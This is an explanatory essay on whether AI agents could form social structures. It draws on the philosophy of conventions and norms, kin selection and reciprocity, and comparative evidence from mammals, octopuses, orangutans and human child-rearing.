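# Whether artificial agents would form societies, and what makes minds social

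## What counts as a social structure

Sociality is the tendency of individuals to associate, communicate and adjust to one another beyond chance encounters. Humans are unusually social, and ants, wolves, many fish and most primates are also social. In the past few years, researchers and companies have also put groups of AI agents in simulated towns, on discussion sites and on shared software projects. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools and memory, that acts over many steps towards a goal. Biology, philosophy and computer science can each help answer whether such agents would form societies and what makes any mind social.

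It is hard to learn what makes minds social by studying humans, because humans have so many possible causes of sociality at once. People die, so anything worth keeping has to pass to someone else. Their children are helpless for years, and hardly anyone can find food, shelter and safety alone. People can't transfer knowledge directly between minds, so they have to talk. Most people also like company and care what others think of them. Every human population has all of these traits, so comparing populations can't show which ones make people social. AI agents may lack several of them. An operator can copy an agent, pause it for a month, or give it the same memory as another agent.

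The definition of "society" can also decide too early whether artificial agents could form one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, a society is traditionally understood to more or less supply its own people. It arguably has to reproduce its membership sexually, educate it, have its own language, provide for itself and be capable of political independence. No group of programs could meet that definition, however its members interacted. But a group can have a social structure without being a society, as a chess club does, so it is more useful to look for a social structure, meaning a lasting pattern of relations among separate decision-makers that changes how they behave.

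The idea of social structure owes much to the study of animals. The ethologist Robert Hinde described how repeated interactions give rise to relationships, and relationships to social structure, a framework that *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change* adopts. Group size is a separate matter, which *Social complexity as a driving force of gut microbiota exchange*, a work on primates, places under "social organisation" along with composition and cohesion. In *A framework for conceptualizing dimensions of social organization in mammals*, Prox and Farine (2019) identified eight dimensions of social organisation across 208 species and kept them separate from social structure, mating and the care of young. The separation matters for AI because anyone with enough computing power can start ten thousand agents, but the number of agents doesn't show whether they interact.

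### Aggregation, coordination and cooperation

Moths round a street lamp are an aggregation. The lamp draws each of them, and each would be there if the others were not.

Individuals need to coordinate when the best action for each depends on what the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each scores 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't, and neither cares which place it is. Neither can gain by cheating, so their only difficulty is making the same guess. The problem is much the same when interests conflict slightly. When a phone call drops, each caller would prefer that the other call back and pay, but would rather pay than lose the conversation.

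Cooperation, in the narrow sense, involves a temptation not to cooperate. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the encyclopedia's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who defects therefore gains a point if the other cooperates and loses nothing if the other defects, but if both reason this way, each gets 0 instead of 2. The economist Robert Sugden gives an everyday example in which two academics swap houses for a sabbatical, and each could save effort by leaving the other's house in a mess.

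Biologists often use "cooperation" more loosely, for any joint activity that benefits the participants. The narrow sense requires a stake, something an agent itself can gain or lose depending on how an interaction turns out. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that cooperation is a problem only for agents whose interests can conflict, and that a language model has learned to predict accounts of the problem without ever facing it. Their point about the concept seems sound whether or not they are right about AI agents. Two programs that work together smoothly may only be coordinating, so smooth joint work doesn't show that they are cooperating in the narrow sense.

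### Conventions, norms and institutions

A convention is a shared way of acting that each member of a group follows because the others do, such as driving on the right in the United States. Everybody eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because people would do both whatever their neighbours did.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis of convention in 1969. For Lewis, a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone must also want the last person to conform once all the rest do. And there must be an alternative regularity that people would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everybody had followed it instead. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know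 it, and so on without end.

That is a demanding requirement for a driver. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected with the case of an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. They know of no alternative, but their language is surely still conventional, since they could have learned another with the same effort. The looser definition above keeps the core of Lewis's account, that each participant conforms because the others do, but doesn't require participants to understand their own situation. This is helpful for AI agents, because people disagree so much about what the agents understand.

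A norm is a shared standard whose breach draws disapproval or punishment. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes norms from conventions by whether following them serves the individual's immediate interest. Using the same language as everyone else immediately benefits someone who wants to communicate, whereas paying taxes requires sanctions because each person does better in the short term by not paying while others pay. She also imagines the last person alive on Earth, for whom a broken chair would still exist but truth-telling would no longer be a norm, because nobody would be left to talk to or to expect the truth.

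The distinction between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further and holds that a convention, such as sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, can carry an "ought" even when few people keep it.

Norms often apply differently to different members of a group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* includes this in its definition. Once such rules attach to positions that different people can occupy, they may form an institution, which is a system of rules and roles that persists when the individuals who fill the roles change. The United States Supreme Court, for example, has persisted through many complete changes of judges. Its roles also depend on one another, since a judge has little to do unless somebody brings a case. A set of unrelated conventions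 lacks that unity and so isn't an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the left, calling Australia "Australia" and eating with chopsticks.

### Three tests

These definitions suggest three tests for a social structure.

1. There is more than one decision-maker, each with its own state.
2. The pattern of relations among them outlasts single encounters.
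3. The pattern changes what the members do.

"State" covers whatever a decision-maker currently knows, remembers and is in the middle of doing. A decision-maker has its own state if that state can differ from its neighbours'. The relations in the second test may hold between roles as well as between individuals. Otherwise the Supreme Court would fail, because its justices change. The third test excludes patterns that exist only for an observer. For example, the people in a city who were born on a Tuesday form a stable set, but they fail this test because nobody acts differently for belonging to it.

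The first test is hard to apply to a single individual. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) concerns convention-like patterns that help one individual's past and future selves coordinate. Someone who always leaves the keys in the same bowl has solved a problem much like the restaurant one, since any bowl would do as long as the earlier and later selves use the same one. In a human, these selves mostly don't count as two decision-makers, because the later one inherits nearly all of the earlier one's memories and aims. But this depends on how much carries over, and in an AI agent that can be very little.

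### Models, instances and contexts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict how a text continues. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, *f*(*p*) → *a*. The function stores nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember how a conversation began because another program pastes the earlier exchanges into each new prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the harness, and an agent of this kind is the model plus its harness. The harness repeatedly builds prompts, runs tools such as a web search when the model's output calls for them, and feeds the results back into the model.

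An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory. The context is the text the instance can currently use: its instructions, what it has read, and what it has written so far. It has a limited length and is lost when the run ends unless the harness saves it. An agent that leaves a note for its next run is therefore like the person with the keys, except that the note may be the only information the next run has.

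Instances can share weights, messages, memory or context, and each has different effects. Shared weights give them the same abilities and habits but no information about each other. Two instances with the same weights soon diverge if their contexts differ, for example if one is fixing a payroll bug and the other is planning someone's holiday. Messages pass information between instances, because the harness puts one instance's output into another's context and the receiver can respond to it. Shared memory is a store of notes or files that several instances can read and write, so what one records on Monday can affect what another does on Tuesday. An operator can also copy a whole context, so that two instances begin with the same past. Whether copies that share this much are one agent or several is a separate question.

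### Five cases

A shoal of fish passes the first test, since each fish has its own eyes and steers its own body. It is also more than an aggregation, because each fish keeps adjusting its speed and heading to its neighbours'. But a typical shoal lacks a history. Fish join, leave and change places, and who swam beside whom need not affect the next shoal. So the fish coordinate without a social structure. If particular fish kept returning to the same partners and behaved differently with them, the fish would have a social structure.

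How impressive the shoal looks has no bearing on whether it has a social structure. Downes and colleagues point out that simple rules can easily produce patterns of this sort. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four rules, produces shapes that glide across the screen, and the program Boids produces flocks from a few rules about near neighbours, but neither contains anything like friendship.

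An ant colony passes all three tests. Its workers sense and act separately. The division between egg-laying queens and workers that mostly do not breed persists as workers die and others replace them, and a worker's job depends partly on what she finds her nestmates doing. Biologists call such a colony a superorganism, a group whose members act for the whole so consistently that it behaves like one organism. The name can mislead, because the colony's unity comes from many small decisions by separate ants. Whether the colony has a social structure does not depend on how evolution produced this behavior.

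Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man o' war, are relatives of the jellyfish that live as colonies functioning as single bodies. A colony's members, called zooids, all come from one fertilised egg, stay joined for life and specialise, some in catching food and others in reproduction. The colony clearly passes the second and third tests, because the zooids' relations last and each zooid's place in the colony governs what it does. A heart and a liver would pass those two tests as well, so the first test has to decide the case. The siphonophore largely fails it, because a zooid has hardly any course of action open to it that isn't also the colony's. Genetic identity isn't the reason it fails, since identical twins also come from one fertilised egg and are two people. By the same reasoning, identical weights can't be enough to make two instances one decision-maker.

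A market can count as a social structure even if its members neither know nor like one another. Buyers and sellers make their own decisions, the roles and the currency outlast any one sale, and prices change what everyone does. No one has to be in charge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prisoners of war converged on cigarettes as money without central guidance. A market doesn't need courts either. The encyclopedia counts a long-standing system of informal exchange between societies with no laws in common as an institution. But a market does need trust, which Bicchieri traces to reciprocity, the practice of helping those who have helped, or can be expected to help, in return. Two travellers who swap a knife for a blanket and never meet again have made a trade, but they don't form a market unless that trade is part of a wider practice.

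A thousand instances of one model, each answering a different person's question, barely pass the first test, because each has its own context and therefore its own state. They clearly fail the other two. No instance has any relation to the rest, and each would answer the same way if the other 999 had never started. Their answers will still look alike, down to favorite phrases, because the instances share the same weights, not because any instance is following another. An observer might mistake this likeness for a shared culture.

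Once the instances are connected, they can form a lasting relation that alters what they do. For example, they might share a file of notes, and over some weeks most of them might come to rely on the notes of whichever instance handles billing. Agreement among connected agents is still hard to interpret. When language-model agents settle on a norm, van Duijn and colleagues caution, the norm may have arisen between them or may have come from the human writing they all trained on. The definition of a convention suggests a test, which is to change what the other agents do, keep everything else the same, and see whether the remaining agent follows. If it carries on as before, the agents share a habit rather than a convention.

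### Social drives and reasons to associate

None of the three tests depends on why the members are there. In the restaurant game, both players prefer meeting to not meeting, and the scores could be the same whether they enjoy each other's company or have a contract to sign. Bicchieri also treats why people want to coordinate as a separate issue from how they do it.

Discussing AI requires distinguishing a social drive from a reason to associate. A social drive is a desire for other individuals themselves, for their company or for standing in their eyes. A reason to associate is a need for something else that others can help with. A trader who crosses a desert to sell salt has a reason to associate, while an old man who comes to the same market every morning, buys nothing and talks until noon has a social drive. Most people have both and can't tell which is motivating them at a given moment.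 One difference is what makes them stop. The trader would stay home if he had buyers next door, but the old man would still come to the market if he had plenty of food at home. A social drive can even persist after everyone it was directed at is gone. Bicchieri's last person on Earth, a former member of a motorcycle gang, might still put on the gang's red bandanna out of nostalgia.

An AI agent with no wish for company could still have good reason to deal with others that held information, tools or permissions it lacked, and the resulting relations might pass all three tests. People already trade in markets with others they would not choose as friends. Such relations would not be evidence of a social drive. An agent's statement that it is lonely is also weak evidence, since it learned to write from people who were lonely. Stronger evidence would be an agent that kept seeking out other agents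 without being told to, even when this hindered its task and it got nothing from them except their company.

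## Why some animals live in groups and others live alone

Many animals do well living alone. In *Correlated evolution of social organization and lifespan in mammals*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted 974 mammal species by whether they live alone, in pairs or in groups. They listed 497 as solitary, 412 as group-living and 115 as pair-living, with 50 species in more than one category. If about half of these mammals live alone, group living must have disadvantages as well as benefits.

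The most obvious benefit of living in a group is safety. If a lion kills one zebra per attack, a zebra in a herd of fifty has a one in fifty chance of being the victim, so it is safer there unless the herd attracts fifty times as many attacks as a lone zebra would. A herd also has more eyes to spot the lion, and a lion finds it harder to single out one animal from a fleeing crowd. Groups may also find food faster, and can defend it against rivals. Jones, Healy and Jones (2026), in *Social Organisation Predicts Lifespan in Mammals*, list drawbacks of group living: competition for food and mates, conflict within the group, the spread of disease, and greater visibility to predators. The balance depends a good deal on the animal's diet and predators. Zebras lose little by grazing together, because there is usually enough grass for all. A tiger that stalks deer in thick forest would probably gain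 few extra kills from a partner, and would have to share each one.

None of these benefits requires one zebra to help another. Each stays with the herd for its own safety, and the others are safer as a side effect. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, and it may be enough to explain a lot of animal grouping. It is harder to explain why an animal would help another when doing so lowers its own chances of surviving or reproducing.

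### Hamilton's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to illustrate the problem. A monkey that gives an alarm call warns the others but makes a predator likelier to attack it, while a monkey that keeps quiet still benefits from everyone else's calls. Quiet monkeys should leave more offspring, and calling should die out. Biologists class behaviour such as alarm calling as altruism regardless of the animal's motives, because they measure both the cost to the caller and the benefit to others in expected offspring.

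The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a solution in 1964. A gene that makes its carriers help others can spread if the animals they help tend to carry it too. Suppose each act of help costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring, and suppose for simplicity that offspring inherit the gene from one parent. Let *p* be the fraction of the population that carries the gene. Relatedness, *r*, is how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to share the helper's genes. The recipient then carries the gene with probability

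*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*.

For a stranger, *r* is 0 and the probability is just *p*. For a clone, *r* is 1 and the recipient is certain to carry it. Each act changes the number of carriers by *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c*, and the size of the whole population by *b* − *c*. The gene becomes more common only if the first number is more than *p* times the second:

*b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* > *p*(*b* − *c*).

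Moving everything to the left gives (1 − *p*)(*rb* − *c*) > 0. Since *p* is less than 1 until everyone has the gene, the condition is simply

*rb* > *c*.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Suppose the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, which gives a product of 1.5, so selection favours helping. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25, which gives 0.75, so it does not. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

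Selection can act only on genes that vary, because a gene that every animal already carries can't become more common. Relatedness therefore measures how much more genetically alike two animals are than is average for their population. People sometimes argue that selection ought to favour helping every member of a species because they share nearly all their genes, but the genes they all share don't count towards relatedness.

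The rule describes what selection favours, not what an animal wants. Serious Science's *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas* describes ants that close their nest from the outside each evening. The ants left outside die of cold overnight, but the colony inside is safer from predators. These ants need not know who their relatives are, or care about them. Selection can work through simpler habits, such as feeding whatever is in the nest, which leads a reed warbler to feed an unrelated cuckoo chick until the chick is several times its size. The rule also doesn't measure affection in animals that feel it, since people can love an adopted child as much as any other.

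Theorists still disagree about how general the rule is, as Birch explains in *Relatedness and altruism*. The derivation above assumes that costs and benefits add up. Often they don't, for instance when a job takes two helpers and one alone achieves nothing. Some theorists keep the rule general by defining *b* and *c* as statistical averages over the whole population, but then nobody can work out their values from a single act of help. The simple version is enough to show why relatives are more likely to help each other, though its threshold of one half for siblings shouldn't be treated as exact.

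### Insect colonies and clones

Sterile workers seem hard to explain by natural selection because they leave no offspring. *Evolution of Cooperation* explains them by kinship, because a sterile ant that helps her relative, the queen, helps to pass on the genes they share. A gene that made every carrier sterile would vanish in one generation, but the genes behind sterility can last because they act only in some carriers. In many ants and bees, whether a female larva becomes a queen or a worker depends largely on what the workers feed her.

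Once a worker can't found a colony of her own, Hamilton's rule becomes very easy to satisfy. She has hardly any offspring to lose, so *c* is close to zero and even a small benefit to the queen's brood outweighs it. Shared reproduction aligns the members' interests in the sense that a worker can do little for her own genes except through the colony.

The alignment isn't complete, as honeybees show. A male bee hatches from an unfertilised egg, so a worker can produce sons without mating. Her relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and only 0.25 to the queen's son, her brother, so selection favours workers who lay eggs. But a honeybee queen mates with ten or more males, which makes most workers half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is only 0.125, so she does better if the queen's sons survive than if most other workers' sons do. Honeybee workers do eat eggs that other workers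 have laid, and some of the peace in a hive comes from this policing rather than from a lack of conflict.

Clones should have no reason to compete over which of them reproduces, since their relatedness is 1 and any of them can pass on the same genes. When food runs out, amoebas of the genus *Dictyostelium* gather to form a stalk topped with spores, and the roughly one in five that form the stalk die. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors this sacrifice when all the amoebas belong to one clone. But when two clones mix, one sometimes contributes less than its share of the stalk and more than its share of the spores.

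An animal's body is also a clone, made of cells descended from one fertilised egg. A mutation can make one line of cells divide at the expense of the rest, and the result may be cancer. Tumour cells still help one another, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers whether relatedness and reciprocity could explain why. Cancer is an example of how close copies can come into conflict if small differences affect which of them reproduce. AI copies don't reproduce in this way, so they need separate treatment.

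### Helping those who help back

Relatedness can't explain why unrelated animals help each other. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that an animal may gain by helping another that later returns the favour. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the payoffs for a single encounter. If both animals help, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, it gets −*c* and the other gets *b*. With the same benefit (*b* = 3) and cost (*c* = 1), these payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3, which again form a prisoner's dilemma.

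Now suppose that after each encounter there is a chance *w* of another one. On average the pair will meet 1/(1 − *w*) times. Two animals that go on helping for as long as the other does will each earn *b* − *c* every time. An animal that never helps earns *b* from such a partner once, and nothing afterwards. So cheating doesn't pay if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*,

which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. The chance of meeting again must exceed the cost divided by the benefit, here one third. If it is exactly one third, the pair expects 1.5 encounters at 2 points each, a total of 3, which is just what the cheat gets. If it is one half, they expect two encounters and 4 points, and helping is better. Hamilton's rule has the same threshold, because *rb* > *c* can also be written *r* > *c*/*b*.

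The condition shows that helpers can hold out against cheats once helping is common, but not how helping begins. A single helper among cheats loses 1 point on first meeting each of them and gets nothing back. The animals also have to recognise one another, remember what happened, and cope with mistakes. The best-known strategy in *Game theory in biology* is tit-for-tat, which starts by helping and then copies the partner's last move. If one of two tit-for-tat players refuses by accident, they will go on refusing each other in turn, so more forgiving strategies can do better.

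Long lives make the condition easier to meet. Suppose two neighbours can exchange favours once a year, and each has a 50% chance of surviving until the next exchange. The chance that both survive is 25%, which is too low with these payoffs. If each has a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that both survive rises to 81%. But *w* depends on encounters, not directly on years. Two mice that meet every night could exchange dozens of favours even if both die before the age of two. A long life matters most where chances to help are rare, or where animals need a long time to learn whom to trust.

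*Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* describes reciprocity as common in humans but rare in most other social animals, including other primates. Reindeer mothers are a possible exception, since they nurse one another's calves (*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity*). Many species live long enough to trade favours but apparently don't, so something else must usually be missing, perhaps favours worth returning or the memory to keep track of partners. Humans have an unusual amount of both, along with shared child-rearing and culture.

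### Do long-lived animals live in groups?

If long life led to reciprocity and reciprocity led to groups, long-lived animals should be more social, and they appear to be. Zhu and colleagues found that group-living mammals live longer than solitary ones. The difference remained after they adjusted for body size, which was necessary because large animals tend to live longer whether or not they live in groups.

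Zhu and colleagues then used the mammals' family tree to estimate whether long life or group living tends to come first. Short-lived lineages became long-lived about four times as often if they lived in groups (11.86 against 2.86, on the model's scale). Lineages turned to group living at the same rate, 11.86, whether they were long-lived or short-lived, and the researchers suggest that long life does not promote grouping.

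That counts against the simple chain from long life to society, but less heavily than two identical rates might suggest, because the statistical method can set rates equal when the data don't clearly separate them. The match means only that the analysis detected no difference. The strength of the link also depended on the definition of "long-lived". In repeated runs on random subsets of the species, 63% supported a connection with group living when the cut-off was 26 years, and 98% did when it was 35. Living in a herd also isn't evidence of reciprocity. Long life could well make reciprocity more likely among animals that already live together without causing them to form groups.

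Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,436 mammal species that neither fly nor glide. After adjusting for body mass and shared ancestry, they found that maximum lifespans were about 15% longer in group-living species than in solitary ones, and about 18% longer in pair-living species. These estimates are uncertain, with ranges of about 2% to 30% for groups and 2% to 37% for pairs. The check is only partly independent, because 749 of the species were also in the earlier study. In a subset of 611 species with known activity periods, nocturnal group-living mammals had no clear lifespan advantage.

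Groups lived no longer than pairs, which is odd if safety in numbers is the reason for the longer lives. Jones and colleagues suspect disease, which spreads more easily in larger groups. Disease might also explain why an earlier study of 253 species by Kamilar and colleagues found no relation between group size and lifespan.

The correlation between group living and long life has several possible explanations. Groups may protect their members from predators, so that more of them reach old age and selection favours bodies that last. Or slow-living animals may have more time to form bonds whose benefits come late. A safe habitat could also favour both long life and group living without either causing the other. Part of the correlation may come from how lifespans are recorded. A species' maximum recorded lifespan tends to rise as people record more individuals, and Jones and colleagues couldn't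 separate wild animals from captive ones. If zoos and biologists give more attention to social species, those species will seem to live longer.

Studies within a single species avoid some of these problems, but their results differ. Female chacma baboons with strong, stable bonds live longer than those with weak ones, whereas in female yellow-bellied marmots friendly relationships are associated with shorter lives. Even in the baboons, the bonds may not cause the longer lives, since a healthy baboon may find it easier to keep her friends.

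### Octopuses

People also often link intelligence to group living. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, complex minds evolved to handle group life, with its alliances, rivals and chances to learn from others. Apes, dolphins and crows fit this hypothesis fairly well, but octopuses don't, because they are intelligent and mostly solitary.

*Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviews the abilities of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Octopuses take lids off jars to reach prey, and some carry coconut shells to hide in later. An octopus has up to 500 million nerve cells. Yet cephalopods typically live for six months to two years, compared with more than 15 years for crows and their relatives and more than 40 for apes. Cephalopods form no long-term bonds. An octopus mother guards her eggs but usually dies around the time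 they hatch, so the young can't learn from her.

Amodio and colleagues trace both the cleverness and the short lives of octopuses to their ancestors' loss of the outer shell about 275 million years ago. Without it, they could move into new habitats and hunt varied prey in crevices, where flexible behaviour was useful. But they were also more vulnerable to predators, and an animal likely to die soon does better to breed early than to build a body that lasts. By contrast, the nautilus, a cephalopod that kept its shell, lives up to 20 years and breeds several times.

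Newer evidence also points to habitat. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those living on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, which fits the idea that complex surroundings reward learning. Gregarious species had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, though the estimate was too uncertain to show a real difference. The same was true among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species alone, so the result doesn't come only from big-brained, solitary octopuses.

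One clear exception refutes the claim that intelligence requires society, but it doesn't show that society never matters. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relation between sociality and cognition overall, although most of the studies concerned mammals and birds. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Octopuses may also have faced some hard social problems, because a mating attempt can end with one partner eating the other.

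Octopuses usually live alone, but they may be capable of more social behaviour. Some gather where shelter is scarce, although *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* notes that they won't shelter near each other if they have a choice. *In the line of fire* describes two crowded sites where octopuses threw debris that fairly often hit their neighbours. But mated pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus have been known to share a den and even food.

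A well-known experiment seemed to reveal a hidden sociability in octopuses. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, gave octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), a drug that makes people feel more sociable. Each octopus could move between three chambers, one with an object and one with another octopus inside a perforated container. The researchers reported that after the drug, the octopuses spent more time near the other animal and touched its container with the undersides of their bodies.

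The drug may have the effect Edsinger and Dölen reported, but this experiment can't establish it. In a commentary, Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) point out that the experiment involved four octopuses and had no placebo group. Three of the four had already been through similar trials, so they may have learned that a caged octopus couldn't hurt them. Edsinger and Dölen also reused data from an earlier trial as the baseline for those three, without saying so. Octopuses also touch many lifeless objects with their undersides.

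Wild octopuses that hunt with fish provide much better evidence. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 hunts in the Red Sea and reconstructed each animal's path in three dimensions. When one animal moved off, they checked whether another followed it or stayed put until it came back. Goatfish most often led the way to new places. The octopus had the most influence overall, mainly because the fish tended to turn back if it didn't come. It also punched fish, especially blacktip groupers, which mostly wait for others to find the prey.

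Octopuses seemed to benefit from hunting with fish. When hunting alone, they covered a rock or coral with their webbed arms about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for 4.6 seconds each time. With blue goatfish, they did so only 2.4 times, but for 13.8 seconds each time. Sampaio and colleagues couldn't count the prey, so they placed baited and empty structures near octopuses. The octopuses stayed longer over the baited ones, so longer coverings probably mean more catches.

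Explaining these hunts requires neither Hamilton's rule nor a long life. An octopus and a goatfish have no relevant kinship, and the goatfish is hunting for its own food. The octopus has a reason to associate with the goatfish but shows no sign of wanting company for its own sake. It adjusts to particular partners with some skill, even though it lives for only a year or two and mostly avoids other octopuses.

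### Orangutans

Orangutans are great apes that can live for more than 50 years, yet adults spend most of their time alone. Long life and intelligence together evidently don't compel an animal to live in a group. The table that Amodio and colleagues use to compare cephalopods with clever vertebrates obscures this exception because it lists apes as a whole as group-living.

The usual explanation for why orangutans live mostly alone is food. They eat a lot of fruit, and in many of their forests one tree can't feed several large apes for long. Adults also have few predators, so living in a group would add little safety to make up for sharing food. Where fruit is more plentiful, as in parts of Sumatra, orangutans spend more time together.

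Orangutans that live alone as adults still know one another. Females often settle near their mothers, and males announce themselves with calls that carry through the forest. A young orangutan stays with its mother for seven or eight years and watches closely what she eats and how she gets it. Orangutans in some Sumatran forests use sticks to pry seeds out of a spiny fruit, while those in other forests with the same fruit don't, which suggests that the young learn the technique from their elders. An octopus, by contrast, has to work out nearly everything for itself.

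## How short lives, child-rearing and mutual dependence made humans social

Humans are great apes too, but no human population lives as orangutans do. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes how even hunter-gatherers live in bands of 30 to 50 people that regularly exchange members, so that a tribe of hundreds or thousands shares one social network. One explanation is that a single mind can learn only a little in a lifetime, another is that raising children takes a lot of time and effort, and a third is that nobody can manage some tasks alone. All three could be true, and researchers mostly argue over which came first and how much each explains.

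### Short lives and closed minds

A person who lives to eighty has about 700,000 hours, and sleeps through perhaps a third of them. Everything that person learns first-hand has to fit into the rest. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, puts the upper bound at well under a million hours. He traces much of human intelligence, and the social arrangements that support it, to three limits:

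1. People have limited time in which to learn.
2. Each person has one brain, with a fixed capacity.
3. People can't copy the contents of one brain directly into another.

The third limit is encapsulation, which means that one mind's knowledge and states cannot be copied directly into another. This makes the other two limits much harder to escape. If people could copy their memories, Griffiths points out, it might not matter much if a tiger ate one of them, because someone else could carry on with everything that person had learned. People could also divide a problem among many brains and combine the results.

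People need substitutes for copying, and Griffiths derives several social practices from that need. Teaching saves time because a teacher can pick out the most useful examples, which the learner would otherwise have to find by chance. Language comes closer to copying than showing alone does, and writing lets people learn from the dead. Division of labour also helps, because a potter who makes pots all day sees far more of them crack than a farmer who makes one a year, and so learns more about clay. The farmer can benefit from what she has learned by trading with her. Institutions such as scientific journals accumulate what many specialists find, and continue to do so after those specialists die.

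Limited computation also affects what people can teach. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but storing the shortest solutions takes a huge table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. A method that breaks a problem into parts is easier for one brain to use and easier to explain to someone else.

Griffiths uses an algorithm called the particle filter to show how a group can learn more than any of its members. It relies on Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after a new observation *d*ₙ:

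*p*(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) ∝ *p*(*d*ₙ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ₋₁).

In words, a hypothesis's new probability is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how well it predicted the latest observation. Suppose half the fishers in a village believe fish bite best at dawn and half believe they bite best at dusk. This year's catches are three times as likely if the dawn theory is right. If young people choose their teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's theory predicted the catches, about 75% of them will learn the dawn theory. Bayes's rule gives the same figure, though nobody in the village has done the calculation or seen all the evidence. The method depends on learners being able to tell whose predictions were better, which is often difficult.

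These limits can't be enough to explain human society, because other animals have them too. Griffiths himself says that all vertebrates share them, and an octopus that lives for two years has only about 17,500 hours, yet it doesn't teach other octopuses. The limits make shared knowledge valuable to animals that already have some way of sharing it, but something else has to explain how human ancestors came to have one.

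The argument that short lives make society useful is compatible with the earlier point that long lives make reciprocity easier, because the two claims are about different benefits. Short lives make teaching more valuable to the learner. Suppose a skill takes 20 years to work out alone and 5 years to learn from a teacher, and everyone starts at the age of ten. Someone who dies at fifty gets 20 years of use from the skill without a teacher and 35 years with one, a gain of 75%. Someone who lived to a thousand would get 970 years without a teacher and 985 with one, a gain of less than 2%. Mortality also means that knowledge disappears unless somebody passes it on.

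A teacher, however, has to live long enough to learn something and then teach it to a pupil. Long lives allow this, and they also give neighbours time to repay one another's favours. Richerson and Boyd see the human life course as suited to both learning and teaching, with a long childhood for learning and survival past the age of reproduction that helps conserve skills and pass them on. Among the Aché of Paraguay, hunters' returns peak well after their strength does, which suggests that hunting takes many years to master.

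### Children who need more than two parents

A human child eats far more than it produces. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* cites a calculation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that the shortfall is 10–13 million calories by age 18, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a day. Human mothers also have their next child before the previous one is independent. Among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, the average gap between births is 2.7 years. At that rate, a mother whose children all survived would have at least four under age eleven at once.

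Young chimpanzees and other great apes feed themselves once they are weaned, so their mothers can raise them almost alone, but human parents often need help from others. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* reports that in South American hunter-gatherer groups, husbands and wives could not get enough food for themselves and their children on their own. A hunter's catch over 90 days could vary widely because of illness, injury or luck, so families had to share food.

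The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that humans could evolve such slow-growing children only because other group members helped to feed and care for them. This is the cooperative breeding hypothesis. Hrdy and Burkart (2020) report in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* that such helpers occur in about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Minimal care and feeding by others is more common among primates, but only humans and the marmosets and tamarins, a family of small South American monkeys, have extensive help with feeding. In present-day human societies, people other than the mother provide about half of childcare on average after early infancy.

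Hrdy also argues that this arrangement favored babies who were good at reading adults and winning them over. A young chimpanzee clings to a mother who almost never hands it to anyone else. A human baby whose mother had other children, and who spent part of the day with other people, had to attract and keep attention. Babies who did this better would have survived more often, and over many generations this could have produced children who cared what other people were thinking.

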